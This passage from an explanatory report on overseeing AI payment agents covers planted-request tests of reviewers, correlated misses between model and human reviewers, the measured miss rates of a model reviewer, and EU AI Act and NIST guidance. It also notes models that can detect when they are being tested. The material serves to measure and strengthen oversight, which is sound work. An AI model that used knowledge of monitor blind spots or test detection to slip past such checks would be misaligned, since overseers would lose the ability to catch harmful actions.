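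3. The system marks each request where the reviewer can't see it, and discards the change if the reviewer approves it.
4. The tester counts how many planted requests the reviewers approved and how many genuine ones they refused.

Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not which requests are tests. A careful reviewer will phone the supplier named in a request, so the company should warn suppliers before using their names in tests. It should count requests that expire unread separately, because they do no harm but provide no evidence that anyone was paying attention.

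Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If reviewers miss a share p of harmful requests, the chance that they catch all 60 planted ones is

(1 − p)⁶⁰.

This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

After 60 planted requests with no misses, the company can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 5%. One miss in 60 would raise that limit to about 7.7%.

The fleet makes 100 bank-detail changes a day, and one planted request among them is rare enough not to put reviewers on alert. At that rate, stronger evidence takes a long time to collect:

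| Planted requests, none missed | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Time needed at one a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 4 weeks |
| 60 | 4.9% | 12 weeks |
| 100 | 3.0% | 20 weeks |
| 299 | 1.0% | 60 weeks |

Planting all 60 in one day would be faster, but more than a third of that day's requests would be harmful, and reviewers would soon notice.

The calculation treats each planted request as a separate trial that resembles real fraud. Sixty copies of one clumsy forgery would provide far less evidence than the table suggests. The result also applies to the reviewers as a group. If four people each caught all 15 planted requests they received, any one of them could still have a true miss rate of up to 18%.

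### When two controls miss the same cases

Suppose a model reviewer and a human reviewer each miss 20% of harmful requests, and a request needs approval from both. If their errors are independent, both will miss

0.20 × 0.20 = 4%.

If they miss exactly the same requests, the combined miss rate is still 20%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. For cases in between, let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. The combined miss rate is then

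0.04 + 0.16ρ,

so a correlation of 0.5 gives 12%.

To measure how often two controls both fail, a company should therefore give them the same planted requests and count those that get past both, never multiply miss rates that it measured separately. Suppose each control misses 12 of 60 requests. If their errors were independent, two or three requests would get past both. If ten do, the combined miss rate is about 17%, and the second control stopped only two of the requests that the first let through. Anthropic's study of planted commands found this kind of overlap.

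Controls that use different evidence are less likely to fail together. A phone call to Northgate, for example, can expose a forged letter that both reviewers believed.

### Comparing a fleet with and without a control

Planted requests measure how much harm a control catches, but they don't measure its cost. For that, the company needs to compare similar work done with and without the control. It could divide the 50 payment agents into two groups of 25, send each new task to one group at random, and add a model reviewer to one group only. At 1,000 tasks a day, each group would handle about 5,000 in ten working days. Real attacks are too rare to count over such a short period, so the tester plants 100 harmful actions in each group, using dummy records. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

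| | Without the model reviewer | With the model reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Planted harmful actions that took effect | 40 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Tasks completed correctly | 4,900 of 5,000 | 4,800 of 5,000 |
| Staff time on approvals and investigations | 50 hours | 75 hours |
| Median time to complete a task | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Time within which 95% of tasks finished | 10 minutes | 4 hours |

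The reviewer stopped 28 more harmful actions per 100, with a 95% interval of about 16 to 40. The median delay was small, but some tasks waited hours for a person to clear a block. Readers could easily miss these waits if the company reported only the median.

Whether the reviewer is worth using depends on how often harmful actions occur and how much damage they do. If two tasks in every 1,000 contain a harmful action, as in the earlier detection example, 5,000 tasks would contain ten. The reviewer would prevent about three that would otherwise have taken effect, but it would also use 25 staff hours and leave 100 tasks unfinished. That is worthwhile if each of the three would have diverted €18,400, but not if each would only have put the wrong label on an invoice.

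The company can test a new control by running it in the background and recording what it would have blocked. This measures false alarms safely, although it can't show how agents or staff would react to the blocks. The company shouldn't remove human approval from real bank-detail changes to create a comparison group.

A published benchmark doesn't replace this comparison, because measured miss rates for Claude Code's model reviewer ranged from about 6% to 81%, depending largely on the tasks. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing before deployment can't cover every problem, and that thorough tests of long tasks cost too much for most organisations that deploy agents.

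The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a set of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, calls for evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and for benchmarks that close the gap between measured and real-world reliability. Until such benchmarks exist, the payment company should keep some test cases that no vendor has seen, and repeat its tests whenever an agent's model, tools or instructions change. The tests of forbidden calls need few enough resources to run automatically after every change.

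### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires logging and human oversight for systems it classifies as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, or because it is part of a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

As adopted in 2024, the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. An organisation that uses such a system must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, though a year would suit the payment fleet better.

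The Act also requires effective human oversight. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the people responsible must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, intervene, and override or reverse what it does. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

The payment company's action logs, approval screens and stop procedure would help meet these duties. But the duties don't require temporary credentials, permission tiers or human approval for every write action. Mitchell and colleagues also object that governance frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically do what the rules expect at each decision. A company can easily document that it has named a reviewer, but it would need something like the planted-request test to find out whether that reviewer catches problems.

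These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The new date for Annex I systems is 2 August 2028. The main reasons the regulation gives are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

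High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Agents may soon lose this exemption if regulators treat a new model or tool as a significant change. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

The payment agents are probably not high-risk. The National Law Review, a legal news publication, lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of Annex III uses, and matching invoices with orders doesn't resemble any of them. The agents could become high-risk if the company also used them to rank job applicants or assess people's credit.

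Organisations that provide or use AI systems must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate them, whatever the systems' risk level. These measures must take account of the staff's training and the setting. Under the 2026 regulation, which softened this duty, organisations don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. If the payment company operates in the EU, it should at least train the clerks who instruct agents and review their requests, and keep a record of the training.

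### What NIST has published

NIST's work on agents is still limited to drafts and proposals, and so far it doesn't require companies to adopt any control. A draft concept paper by Booth and colleagues, published in February 2026, describes a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. The standards under consideration include OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM.

Booth and colleagues leave open several questions about controls an auditor might want to test, including how agents can log their actions so that nobody can alter the record unnoticed, and how to link an agent's identity to the person who approves its actions. They limit the project's first phase to agents inside an enterprise and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. The project would therefore help with agent 17's access to the company's own accounting system before it helped a supplier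 decide whether to trust agent 17.

The formal comment period ended on 2 April. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the summary of a conference talk scheduled for 10 November. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) runs the project. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments on a new online resource hub and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. The planned final product is a practice guide with an example system built from commercial products. Organisations could copy that example, but following the guide would be voluntary.

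The "SI" in the page's title stands for "Super Intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026 required US departments and agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST has left its earlier documents unchanged, so anyone searching for its work on agents needs to try both terms. The new name doesn't mean the project now covers a different kind of agent.

NIST is also planning control overlays. Its *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay takes controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls, and adapts them to a particular technology or setting. It can modify a control, add instructions or fill in a value that the catalogue leaves open. An overlay for agents might, for example, set a maximum lifetime for their credentials.

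NIST has not yet set SP 800-53 requirements specifically for AI agents. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page updated on 20 October 2026, lists single-agent and multi-agent systems only as proposed use cases. The page's only detailed outline, from January, covers predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes from past data. US federal agencies must already apply SP 800-53 controls to their own systems, and those controls can cover the computers and accounts that AI agents use. Private companies can adopt the controls voluntarily, or customers may require them by contract.

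Another NIST report, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), covers replies to a separate request about agent security. Respondents widely agreed that established security principles still matter but need adapting for agents. They wanted the government to provide implementation guidance and promote standards.

A company that wants to check its programme before such guidance arrives can use the broader list in the Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents. The report recommends ten principles, including least privilege, traceable identity, auditability, interruptibility and human oversight. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence and tools behind these principles vary widely in maturity. Methods for systems of several agents are among the least developed, so a company whose agents delegate to one another will have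 to rely more on its own tests.
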